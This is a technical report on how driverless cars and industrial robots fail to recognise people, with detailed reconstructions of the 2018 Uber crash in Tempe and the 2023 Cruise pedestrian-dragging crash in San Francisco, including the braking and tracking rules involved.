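# Machines that mistake people for objects: the record of harm and the safeguards

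## How a machine tells a person from an object, and how this fails

Driverless cars, factory robot arms, warehouse vehicles and service robots work close to people and can injure them by driving into, gripping or crushing them. Most have a perception system, the sensors and software a machine uses to detect and identify what is around it. Sometimes the machine doesn't recognize that a person is there. The software may have labelled the person as a bicycle or lost track of them a second earlier, or the machine may have no function for detecting people.

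A missed person is someone the machine does not represent as a person when it acts. A false alarm is a protective reaction, such as a hard stop, to something that was not a hazard. Designers want to reduce both, but reducing one usually increases the other.

### From sensor to brake

Cars have the most elaborate perception systems of these machines. Suppose a woman carrying a large cardboard box steps off a kerb at dusk, forty metres ahead of a car with an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that do all the driving within set conditions.

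The car first senses its surroundings. Cameras record colour and shape. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser light, which produces a cloud of points, some on the woman and some on her box. Radar measures how fast she is moving and also works through heavy rain, fog and dust that block a camera's view, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a company account from the operator of a large driverless taxi service. At this stage the car has only pixels, points and echoes, and has not yet identified a woman in them.

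Detection groups some of those points and pixels into one object and draws a box around it. Classification gives the object a label from a fixed list, such as pedestrian, bicycle, vehicle or unknown. One neural network often does both at once. Tracking then links the detections over time, so that the system treats an object seen in successive frames as one object with a path and a speed. A common method predicts where each object will be in the next frame, looks for a new detection near that spot, and uses it to correct the estimate.

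Prediction extends the path into the next few seconds, and the result can depend heavily on the object's label. In the test car of the 2018 Tempe crash, software gave objects labelled "vehicle" the goal of following their lane and gave objects labelled "other" no goal, as the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Finally, planning software compares the predicted paths with the car's own and brakes, steers or carries on.

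In *To New Beginnings* (2025), a survey of driving software, Stratil, Fent and colleagues point out that errors in detection pass down such a chain into tracking and prediction. If the cardboard box leads the classifier to label the woman as a stationary object, the software may predict that she will stay at the kerb, so the planner does not brake. The car can then hit her even though every step after classification worked as designed.

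These steps are less separate in many newer systems. Waymo began with separate modules for pedestrians, cars and traffic lights and has merged them into fewer, larger models. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi go further, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), with networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an intermediate design, in which one large model still outputs explicit objects and their attributes, and a separate layer checks each proposed path before the car follows it. The difference matters after a crash because a fully end-to-end system, as Stratil and colleagues note, has no explicit perception outputs, so an investigator may find no label in the log to check.

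### Confidence scores and the trade-off between errors

A detector attaches a confidence score to each object it reports, usually a number between 0 and 1. The score is well calibrated if it matches the observed success rate, so that 70 of 100 predictions made at 70% confidence should be correct. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (Riedlinger, Maag and Gottschalk, 2025) gives this definition and adds that neural networks often fall short of it and tend towards overconfidence. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of detectors used outside the conditions they were trained in, reports that calibration that holds under familiar conditions often breaks when conditions change. A score of 0.8 may therefore carry a different risk in fog than on a clear afternoon.

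The designer sets a threshold, and the software discards every detection that scores below it. Suppose the woman with the box scores 0.40 as a pedestrian because the box hides her torso, and a life-size poster of a footballer at the bus stop scores 0.45. Because the poster scores higher, any threshold low enough to keep the woman also keeps the poster. At 0.35 the software keeps both, and the car may brake for the poster, while at 0.5 it discards both and misses the woman.

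*Unsupervised spiking feature learning for event-based pedestrian crossing detection* (2026) reports how many pedestrian crossings one experimental detector caught in synthetic test data under different limits on false alarms. The detector caught 71.6% of crossings at a false-positive rate of 5%, and 83.5% at a rate of 10%. When nine out of ten alerts had to be correct, it caught 42.2%.

Bad weather and darkness worsen the trade-off between missed objects and false detections. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) adjusted a standard camera detector's threshold separately for each condition, so that it missed no more than 20% of objects on average. Their count covers all road objects, not only people. At these settings, the detector produced between 1.6 and 6.2 false detections per image on one set of bad-weather photographs, and between 43 and 117 on night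 images from a second set. With the threshold that worked on clear days, it missed 28% to 36% of objects at night.

Pedestrians close to the car are easier to detect, but even there, eliminating the last few misses can produce many false detections. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025, work dating from 2022), Feifel, Franke and colleagues trained 44 detectors and looked at the 348 clearly visible pedestrians within about 22 metres, the distance an emergency braking system needs at 30 km/h under their assumptions. They lowered each detector's threshold to find a setting that missed none of these pedestrians. Seven detectors still missed one at a threshold of 0.01, which is close to accepting everything. At its safest setting, even the detector with the fewest "ghost detections", boxes unrelated to any pedestrian, produced about one for every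 two images.

A better detector can reduce both missed detections and false alarms. Some of the models that Feifel and colleagues compared missed fewer near pedestrians than others and also raised fewer false alarms. But once the hardware and training are fixed, the designer can only trade one error for the other by moving the threshold. Where to set it depends on how much harm each error does, and false alarms can do harm too. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) simulated cars crossing a junction and found that phantom objects raised the odds of a collision, as missed detections did.

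The score also applies only to objects the detector reports, so a missed object has no score, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes. Ordinary detectors do not estimate the probability that a stretch of road that looks empty is empty, a gap Riedlinger and colleagues set out to fill. Engineers who find needless braking in a log can retune the software, but a miss "leaves no trace at run time", as Taylor and colleagues put it, and is often discovered only because somebody was hurt or a second source of data recorded the person.

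### Machines that stop for anything

A car in traffic cannot stop for every object near its path, because it has to pass parked vans and people on pavements. It relies on object labels to predict which objects are likely to move and where. A slow warehouse vehicle can stop whenever something is in its way, so it may need only class-agnostic detection, which detects that space is occupied without identifying what occupies it.

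The manual page *Field switching and Personnel detection*, from the robot maker MiR, describes laser scanners that monitor a zone around the robot. The zone grows as the robot speeds up. If anything wider than about 70 millimetres enters it, the robot makes a protective stop and stays still until the zone has been clear for at least two seconds. MiR calls the function "Personnel detection", but it does not distinguish people from objects. *Safety Laser Scanners*, from the scanner manufacturer Keyence, describes the same behaviour as stopping for "a person or object".

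Such a machine applies no labels, so it cannot mistake a person for a box, but it can still miss a person because of geometry. MiR warns that the protective zones do not account for feet and that the robot may drive over them, and it advises workers to wear safety shoes.

Labelling objects brings back the risk of labelling them wrongly. Shih, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Field Perception for Safety Enhancement of Autonomous Mobile Robots in Manufacturing Environments*, built three levels of sensing for factory vehicles. The simplest projects a laser line on the floor and reports any break in it. The next estimates the height of whatever broke the line. The third uses a camera and a neural network to name the object, and the vehicle then follows a table of responses, stopping for a hand, a foot or a fallen worker and carrying on over small items such as bolts, washers and marker pens.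 The table prevents many needless stops, but a finger labelled "marker pen" would get the response meant for a marker pen. This error can't happen with the laser line alone, because it doesn't label objects. In tests the laser line detected every medium-sized and large object, and missed only very small or thin things such as rubber bands.

Cars can also use class-agnostic detection alongside labels. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a production-style design in which one branch labels and tracks road users while another fills in an occupancy grid, a map of the ground that marks each patch as free or blocked. The planner checks for collisions against the grid, so a person with the wrong label still blocks a patch of road. The grid is less useful for predicting what happens next. In *LEGO-Motion*, Qian, Miao and colleagues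 (2025) find that methods of this kind represent a scene well but ignore how road users react to one another, which is much of what a driver has to anticipate.

### Five ways to miss a person

Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, sort the perception errors of cars into failures to detect, wrong labels, wrong measurements, and errors that develop over time, such as a lost track or a changing label. Machines that use no labels need a category of their own. For harm to people, five failures cover the ground, each with an invented example:

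- The person is not detected. A man in a dark coat lies on an unlit road, and the software registers only asphalt.
- The person is detected with the wrong label. A child crouching beside a parked van gets the label "litter bin".
- The person gets a label that keeps changing. A woman pushing a wheelchair is a vehicle, then unknown, then a bicycle, and her predicted path changes each time.
- The person is recognised and then lost. A cleaning robot tracks a shopper until she steps behind a display stand, deletes the track, and turns into the aisle where she is standing.
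- The person is never looked for. A light beam tells a packing arm only that something is on the conveyor, and the arm grips a mechanic's forearm.

These failures need different remedies. An occupancy grid may save the mislabelled child but do nothing for the man on the asphalt, whom no sensor channel picked up. Whether a system loses a person it has already recognised depends partly on how long its tracker keeps an object after detections stop. In a worked case in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker drops an object after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more misses lead to a crash. The object in that case is a stopped car, but a tracker can drop a pedestrian by the same rule.

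Presence sensing protects people when detecting something makes the machine stop. In the packing arm, the same signal that would halt a warehouse vehicle starts the grip.

One accident can involve several of these failures, and a backstop can partly compensate for them. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs a 2023 collision in San Francisco in which a driverless taxi run by Cruise tracked a pedestrian, stopped tracking her two seconds before impact, and then tracked her only intermittently. Its software eventually registered "occupied space" ahead, with no stable label, which made the car brake, but too late to avoid her.

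### What counts as harm to a missed person

This report counts an injury or death only if the machine did not represent the victim as a person when it acted. If the machine recognised someone but hit them because they appeared too close or because the software misjudged their path, the case does not count, however serious it was. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), opened an investigation. Education Week (2026) quotes Waymo's statement that its technology "immediately detected" the child as she began to emerge. If Waymo's account is correct, the crash does not count.

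A miss that hurts nobody does not count as harm, and most perception errors seem to be of little consequence, so a detector's miss rate is a poor estimate of its injury rate. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) scored errors on two public driving datasets by how much a phantom object would slow the car, or how hard the car would have to brake or swerve to avoid a missed one. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below their chosen thresholds for a critical error.

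Accident investigations, fleet statistics and controlled tests each cover a different part of the problem. Investigators can sometimes reconstruct, second by second, what the software registered. This is the best way to tell the five failures apart, but investigators study single events, mostly grave ones. Fleet statistics give injury rates per mile or per machine but seldom record whether the machine had recognised the victim. In a controlled test, the experimenter knows where every person is and can count the misses directly, but the test conditions may occur more or less often in the real world than in the test.

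Laboratory research on how people and animals detect living things can identify useful cues, such as the way a body moves, but it does not show that any product uses them well. Decision theory can be used to work out when to treat an uncertain object as a person, given the probabilities and how harmful each kind of error would be. Safety standards specify what a manufacturer has to demonstrate, but compliance does not show how many injuries occur. Trials of protective designs give the most direct evidence of which safeguards work, though many of them measure stops, distances or detections because injuries are too rare to count in a trial of ordinary size.

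## The 2018 Tempe crash, in which the label kept changing

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that a division of the ride-hailing company Uber had fitted with its own experimental automated driving system (ADS). An employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The road was dry, the street lights were on, and no sensor reported a fault. Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 107 metres from the car. During that time, the software labelled her a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never a pedestrian.

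The NTSB reconstructed the approach from data Uber supplied, and adopted its final report, HAR-19/03, in November 2019. Its supporting *Vehicle Automation Report* describes the software in more detail. Early press accounts give slightly different times because they rely on a preliminary report. Fortune's *Uber Self-Driving Car Saw Pedestrian But Still Didn't Stop in Fatal Crash* (2018), for example, says the sensors observed the pedestrian "about six seconds" before impact.

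### The last 5.6 seconds

The table is based on the final report. "Other" was the software's label for an unknown object. Radar supplied the first label, and lidar supplied all the later ones.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
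| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the left lane, beside the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Standing still and travelling along the left lane, alternating |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; emergency declared, braking suppressed |
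| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; alarm sounds, gentle slowdown planned |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | Operator takes the steering wheel |

The car slowed slightly in the last two seconds because it was approaching a planned right turn, not in response to Herzberg.

In the log, the sensors never agreed on a pedestrian, and most of the label changes were between successive lidar labels for Herzberg. The log therefore does not support the account in *Fast or Accurate?* (2022), a paper on trade-offs in automated vehicles, which describes the crash as a conflict between sensors that agreed too late that a pedestrian was present. Cameras may have contributed little, because Herzberg becomes visible in the forward camera's recording only about two seconds before the impact.

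Neither NTSB document fully explains why the classifier never produced the right label. The final report attributes this to the pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, but elsewhere it says that the software could identify pedestrians in such places, though not predict that they would cross. Her bicycle may have caused the wrong labels, but the investigators did not test that.

### From a wrong label to a wrong path

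Uber's software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from the goal assigned to its label. For bicycles and vehicles, the goal was normally to follow their lane. Objects labelled "other" had no goal. The software assumed they would stay where they were, and ignored them unless they were already directly in the car's path. So when it labelled a woman walking towards the car's lane as "other", it did not treat her as an obstacle until she stepped into the lane.

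Each time the software changed Herzberg's label, it also stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* explains that the car treated her as a "brand new object" each time. A single position gives no direction or speed, so the software usually predicted that she would stay still. The label changed at least half a dozen times in four seconds, while she was walking steadily across the road.

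The erased history explains only part of the failure. The label stayed at "bicycle" from 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before impact, long enough for the software to build a new history of her sideways movement. It still predicted that the bicycle would travel along the left lane. The software seems to have given more weight to the goal it assigned with the label than to the motion it observed, so a stable but wrong label would probably not have saved her.

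Labelling her a pedestrian would have helped only if the label had stayed the same. The software assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk either, because its design did not allow for people crossing elsewhere. It could still predict such a crossing from a pedestrian's measured speed and direction, but only while it continuously labelled her a pedestrian. If the label had alternated between "pedestrian" and "bicycle", the software would have lost her tracking history in the same way.

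Uber had reason to expect people in the road there. By the time of the crash, its test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks. The company used motorised dummies to train operators for this situation, but its software had no goal to represent such a crossing.

### Why the car did not brake

The software did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had limited automatic braking to a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), about 70% of the acceleration of gravity, and a "jerk" of 5 metres per second cubed (m/s³). Jerk is the rate at which deceleration changes, so limiting it controlled how quickly braking force could build. The software classed a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required exceeding either limit.

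When the software detected an emergency, it held back braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, or while the operator took over. Uber called this "action suppression" and told the NTSB that it had added the delay out of concern about false alarms. The software did not warn the operator when the delay began.

If the hazard was still there afterwards, the software would brake, up to its limits, if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and began to slow gently, without braking hard to soften the impact. In Tempe, it sounded the alarm and began to slow 0.2 seconds before impact.

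Together, these rules made automatic emergency braking unlikely, so in effect the operator had to handle nearly every real emergency. The one-second wait applied only when the car already needed more braking than the software would use. A second later it would normally need still more, unless the hazard had moved or the operator had acted. The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing braking could be technically reasonable in an experimental system, but found that not braking hard when a crash was unavoidable raised the risk of testing on public roads.

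### Whether the car had time to stop

The calculations in this part are the author's own, from figures in the final report. They treat the braking as ideal.

At 44 mph the car was travelling at 19.7 metres per second. With jerk limited to 5 m/s³, the brakes needed 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach their full 7 m/s². The distance covered in that time is vt − jt³/6, where v is the starting speed, j the jerk and t the time:

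19.7 × 1.4 − 5 × 1.4³ ÷ 6 ≈ 25 metres

By then the car would have slowed to 14.8 metres per second. Stopping from that speed at 7 m/s² takes another 14.8² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 16 metres, for a total of about 41 metres. A car at 44 mph covers 41 metres in 2.1 seconds, so the software had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before the expected impact. Radar had detected Herzberg 3.5 seconds before that point, and lidar 3.1 seconds before it. (The NTSB's report also contains a figure of 2.1 seconds, but that is the time the car would take to come to rest under the hardest braking the road allowed.)

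The car therefore detected the object in time, whatever label it assigned. But it also needed to predict that the object would enter its lane, because Herzberg was not partly in that lane until about 1.5 seconds before impact. A car using only a map of occupied space, without prediction, would have reacted too late to come to a full stop within Uber's braking limits.

The system could have predicted her path from her earlier positions, without knowing what she was. At 5.6 seconds before impact she was about 3 metres from the kerb of the central reservation, and at 3.9 seconds she had just entered the left lane, which by the lane widths in the report began about 6 metres from that kerb. She was therefore walking at roughly 1.8 metres per second. At that speed she would cross the left lane in 2.3 seconds and reach the car's lane about 1.6 seconds before impact, close to the moment at which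 the log first places her there. A straight line through her positions would have indicated the conflict by 3.9 seconds, nearly two seconds before braking had to begin.

When the one-second suppression began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Based on the same figures, braking immediately within Uber's limits would probably have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph. The reduction is small because the jerk limit kept braking force from building up quickly. With the higher jerk limit that Uber adopted after the crash, 20 m/s³, the impact speed would probably have fallen to the low twenties.

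The car could brake harder than the software allowed. Tempe police estimated from the road surface that it could decelerate at an average of 0.92 g, where g is the acceleration of gravity. At that rate it would need about 21 metres to stop from 43 mph, just under the distance it had. Canadian Manufacturing's *Uber self-driving SUV saw pedestrian, did not brake, say U.S. feds* reports a similar view from an outside expert, Kornhauser, that the 20 metres or more then remaining were enough to stop or slow considerably. Because brakes take a moment to act, it is safer to claim that the car could have slowed considerably than that it could have stopped.

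### The factory brakes that Uber had switched off

The XC90 came with Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking (AEB), which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. These functions switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo told the NTSB this was because their radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the brake module had no rule for choosing between two sets of braking commands.

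After the crash, Volvo simulated how its system would have responded, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and crossing angle taken from video of the crash. The system detected at 50 metres that she was on a collision path, warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before impact. With no reaction from the driver, the simulated car avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

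In the 17 successful runs, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, so it did not need to make the full stop assumed in the calculation above.

Volvo had an interest in the result, and it assumed in its simulation that the sensors worked perfectly and that Herzberg walked in a straight line at constant speed. Physical tests give the simulation some support. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove the same model of car at the same speed towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle, in conditions that replicated the crash. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. In earlier tests by the European crash-test programme Euro NCAP, a Volvo S90 with the same generation of equipment avoided a crossing adult at speeds up to 37 mph.

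The factory system was simpler than its replacement, but it could brake without an operator and would brake to soften a collision. The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection without replacing all of its functions.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018. Its internal audit had recommended an independent system that would brake automatically in common emergencies, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*. Uber moved its radars to another frequency and kept Volvo's warning and braking systems on while its own software drove. Engineers at the two companies set rules for which system would have priority when both tried to brake.

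Uber revised its own software so that it kept an object's earlier positions when the label changed and could predict that a pedestrian might cross outside a crosswalk. The company also shortened the suppression period in steps and then removed it, quadrupled the jerk limit, and allowed hard braking even when a collision was unavoidable.

Uber then replayed the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of the software. The new version labelled Herzberg a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, when she was about 88 metres away, and predicted that she would cross the car's path. It began braking more than four seconds before the impact and avoided her.

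Because the new software contained other improvements too, this replay does not show which change mattered. The software also labeled Herzberg correctly early on, so the replay did not test whether keeping the tracking history would have saved her if the label had kept changing, which is what matters for the next person whose label keeps changing.

Uber also reported that removing the suppression had not increased hard braking for false alarms. But by then it was testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph, whereas the Tempe cars had driven at up to 45 mph. The result is weak evidence of whether the original fear was justified at the higher speed.

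### The operator and the company

The last safeguard was the operator, who was watching her phone. Streaming service records show that a television programme was playing throughout the trip. Video from inside the car shows her looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving, including from six seconds to one second before the impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond. In a police test four days later, under the same lighting, an officer driving slowly could see a colleague in dark clothing with a bicycle from 194 metres away.

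The NTSB attributed the operator's inattention partly to automation complacency, the tendency to stop monitoring a machine that seldom fails. She had completed the same loop 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber had put a second employee in each car until autumn 2017, about five months before the crash. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video. Uber's self-driving division had engineers working on system safety, but no operational safety department, safety manager or formal safety plan.

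The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Visual Expert, a website on human factors, objects that this list leaves out the driving system, whose faults included the failure to identify Herzberg as a pedestrian. The NTSB criticised the software in its separate findings, where it said that Uber had not managed the risk that the system would misclassify a pedestrian. But a reader who looks only at the probable cause will count Tempe as a distracted-driver crash. Databases that record one main cause per crash could also omit the system's failure to identify a pedestrian.

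There was no further legal ruling on the design. Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled the civil case out of court, as Ryan et al. (2024) note in *What's my role?*, their analysis of responsibility for the crash.

### How far one case goes

The Tempe crash is well recorded and is enough by itself to prove that a car can detect a person in time to stop, with every sensor working, and still kill her because of how its software uses labels. The NTSB traced each wrong prediction to a rule in the software, which shows that the failure involved several design choices.

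The case is much weaker evidence of how much each rule contributed. The log records one sequence of events, and estimates of what would have happened otherwise come from simulations by the two companies involved, a few track tests and simple calculations. The case also doesn't show that later systems have the same faults, because Uber's was an unfinished prototype from 2018 and the company changed these rules within months. *Fast or Accurate?* uses the crash as its main example but says that it "will certainly not generalize to all potential AV accidents".

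The crash also gives no usable death rate. Uber's records list 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018. Another vehicle hit the test car in 33 of them, and the test car never hit a person. If each of the 50,000 trips covered the full 11.2-mile loop, the fleet had driven about 560,000 miles there before the crash. Its death rate on that route was zero until the evening of 18 March, although the software already contained every rule that failed in the crash.

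## Later road crashes and what investigators found

Uber's software in Tempe mostly ignored objects that it could not identify. By 2023, cars run by Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, did the opposite and treated an unidentified object ahead as a possible person. On 2 October 2023, one of them braked under that rule but still hit a woman, then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) along a San Francisco street. She survived with severe injuries.

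The engineering firm Exponent analysed the car's data for Cruise, which filed a redacted copy of the report with California's utilities regulator (Cruise, 2024). Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, combined Exponent's timings with those in a companion report by a law firm Cruise had hired, so the two reconstructions share nearly all their evidence. Koopman advises readers to assume that the commissioned reports show Cruise in the most favourable light possible.

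### The Cruise crash, second by second

The empty robotaxi was waiting at a red light, with a human-driven Nissan in the lane to its left. When the light turned green, both cars set off across the junction. A woman then stepped into the crosswalk on the far side, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. Times in the table count from the moment the robotaxi hit her.

| Seconds | Robotaxi's speed (mph) | Event |
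|---|---|---|
| −38.3 | – | Software labels the woman a pedestrian and begins tracking her |
| −7.9 | 5.5 | She steps into the crosswalk |
| −5.3 | 13.5 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane and enters the Nissan's |
| −4.7 | 15.0 | She stops, because oncoming traffic blocks her way |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −2.0 | – | Software drops her track; later detections come and go |
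| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane |
| −0.41 | – | Software predicts a collision |
| −0.3 | – | Software labels her a pedestrian for the last time |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | Software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | 18.6 | The robotaxi hits her |
| 1.78 | 0 | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | – | It starts to pull over, dragging her at up to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 | 0 | Final stop |

The software labeled the woman correctly and tracked her steadily for more than half a minute. It also correctly predicted that she would be out of the robotaxi's lane before the car arrived, so the car sped up by 8 mph during the 2.6 seconds she spent crossing that lane. Koopman notes that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and that the extra speed left less time to react to a surprise.

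The software also had enough information to foresee the first collision. About 4.8 seconds before the robotaxi hit the woman, the paths it predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them. But the planner compared those paths only with the robotaxi's route, so a crash between two other road users did not affect its plan. Cruise staff later called the scenario an "insane hypothetical". Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, replies that a pedestrian hit in one lane can foreseeably land in the next. Software can slow the car even if it cannot predict where the pedestrian will land.

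The Nissan carried the woman on its bonnet and then its roof for about 1.7 seconds. During that time the robotaxi's software still labelled her a pedestrian now and then, but it no longer had a continuous track from which to work out her position and speed. It registered an unknown object and a patch of occupied space ahead. The rule for unidentified objects made the car brake for that space, but it slowed by only half a mile an hour before it hit her.

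### Whether the robotaxi could have stopped

Exponent calculated that the car would have avoided the woman if its software had commanded braking 0.78 seconds before impact, when she landed in its lane about 6.5 metres ahead. The software sent the command roughly half a second later. Exponent accepted that braking during that half-second might have made the impact less severe, but did not estimate by how much.

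A car that waited for something to enter its lane before braking would probably have hit her too, because no real system reacts instantly. But the first collision was an earlier reason to brake. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did, which was about 2.1 seconds (2.9 − 0.78) before the last moment for braking. Software that took two seconds to respond to the first collision could still have stopped the car in time.

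This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's conclusion that the robotaxi might have been unable to avoid her even if its software had reacted to the Nissan's impact. The conclusion fits human drivers better, because Exponent gives 2 to 3 seconds as their typical response time to an unexpected hazard at night, and only drivers at the fast end of that range would have stopped in time.

### Why the car moved with a woman underneath it

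After a collision, Cruise's software chose a response based on what the car had hit, which side of the car was hit and how serious the collision seemed. After a frontal collision with a person, the car should have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was. The software instead registered a side impact, for which the response was to pull over out of traffic.

The missing label did not cause this mistake, because when choosing the response, the software treated everything except motor vehicles and other large objects as a person. An unlabelled object therefore received the same treatment as a pedestrian. The conservative default, a rule that an uncertain object counts as a person until shown otherwise, worked in this case.

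The software mistakenly placed the woman beside the car instead of in front of it. To decide which side of the car had been hit, it used the tracks it had just before impact. By then the car's own body hid most of her from its lidars, and the resulting track was based on the only part still in view, one raised leg bent out towards the next lane.

Even after registering a side impact, the car could have stayed still, because it had already stopped in the outermost lane, where the pull-over was supposed to take it. But its map labelled the edge of that lane wrongly, so the software did not accept the spot as a stopping place. The car moved off about 0.05 seconds after stopping.

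One of the car's side cameras had the woman's feet and lower legs in view the whole time. The software briefly detected her legs but neither labelled nor tracked them. Koopman suspects that the software's training data contained no pictures of legs sticking out from under a car. The car stopped only because her body was holding back its wheels. One wheel's rotation no longer matched the others', and the software treated the mismatch as a malfunction. Otherwise the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

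Exponent found no failed sensor or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. Engineers use the term "functional insufficiency" for this kind of hazard, in which nothing is broken but the design cannot cope with the situation. Exponent also concluded that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

### Koopman's proposal to wait

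The robotaxi connected to staff at Cruise's remote assistance centre in Arizona within about five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that a car that may have hit a person should not move until a remote operator has confirmed that it is safe to do so.

This rule is attractive because it doesn't require better perception. The car had registered a collision, and its software already treated the object as a possible person, so the rule would have kept the car still despite the wrong position and the faulty map.

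The rule depends on the remote operator's judgement, and the evidence on that is mixed. One operator reported seeing the woman thrown onto the bonnet and hearing the bumps. Yet Cruise at first classed the crash as minor, which its lawyers' report attributes to a description from the remote centre. The first video clips the car sent also ended before the dragging. An operator would need live views of the ground on every side, and even those might not show a person who was entirely under the car.

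Waiting also leaves a stopped car in the road. San Francisco officials had complained for months about robotaxis blocking traffic and emergency crews, and Koopman suggests that Cruise may have programmed the immediate pull-over in response, though the published reports do not confirm this. He still considers a short wait justified after a detected collision, and says a safety driver in the car would probably have prevented the dragging.

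### What the recall covered

Cruise recalled the software in 950 driverless cars on 2 November 2023. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes the defect as a tendency to pull over after certain collisions when the car should stay still, for example after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground. The report states that the updated software would have kept the car still on 2 October, but does not describe the change.

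Cruise estimated from past driving data and simulations that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles by the time of the crash. One such collision by then would be unsurprising if the rate were one per 10 million miles, but would have had only about a 5% chance of happening if it were one per 100 million.

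The recall dealt only with what the car did after a collision. It did not cover the loss of tracking, the acceleration towards a pedestrian or the planner's failure to account for a crash in the next lane.

Since 16 October 2023, NHTSA had also been investigating the wider question of whether Cruise's cars drove cautiously enough around pedestrians. It had two reports of crashes involving pedestrians, and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System* (2025) records that the agency closed the inquiry in January 2025, citing the recall and the end of Cruise's operations. The agency made no finding on whether the cars were cautious enough.

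Cruise left the dragging, which the robotaxi began by itself, out of the reports it had to send NHTSA one day and ten days after the crash. Those reports accurately described a car that braked hard and hit a woman whom another driver had thrown into its path. Cruise included the dragging only in the 30-day report, and by then California had suspended the company's permits.

### Reports about Cruise and children

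In November 2023 The Intercept, an American news site, citing internal Cruise documents, reported that the company's safety staff had warned that its cars might not take extra care around children. After one set of simulations, staff could not rule out that a driverless car would have hit a child. In a separate test, a car detected a toddler-sized dummy but still struck it with a side mirror at 28 mph. Part of the problem, according to the documents, was that the cars had encountered so few small children that staff had little data for estimating the risk.

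Cruise replied that its cars treated children as a special category of pedestrian because children can behave unpredictably. It estimated that its cars would hit a child about once every 300 million miles, and said they had never hit one on the road.

Both accounts could be true, because a company's cars can drive five million miles without hitting a child and the company can still know little about how they would behave around children. The failure in the dummy test also differed from the one in the October crash. On the published evidence, the car detected the dummy but misjudged either its own clearance or how much room a toddler needs.

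### Tesla's cameras in glare and dust

Cruise's car lost track of a woman it had clearly detected seconds earlier, whereas in the Tesla crashes NHTSA is investigating, the cameras had poor visibility.

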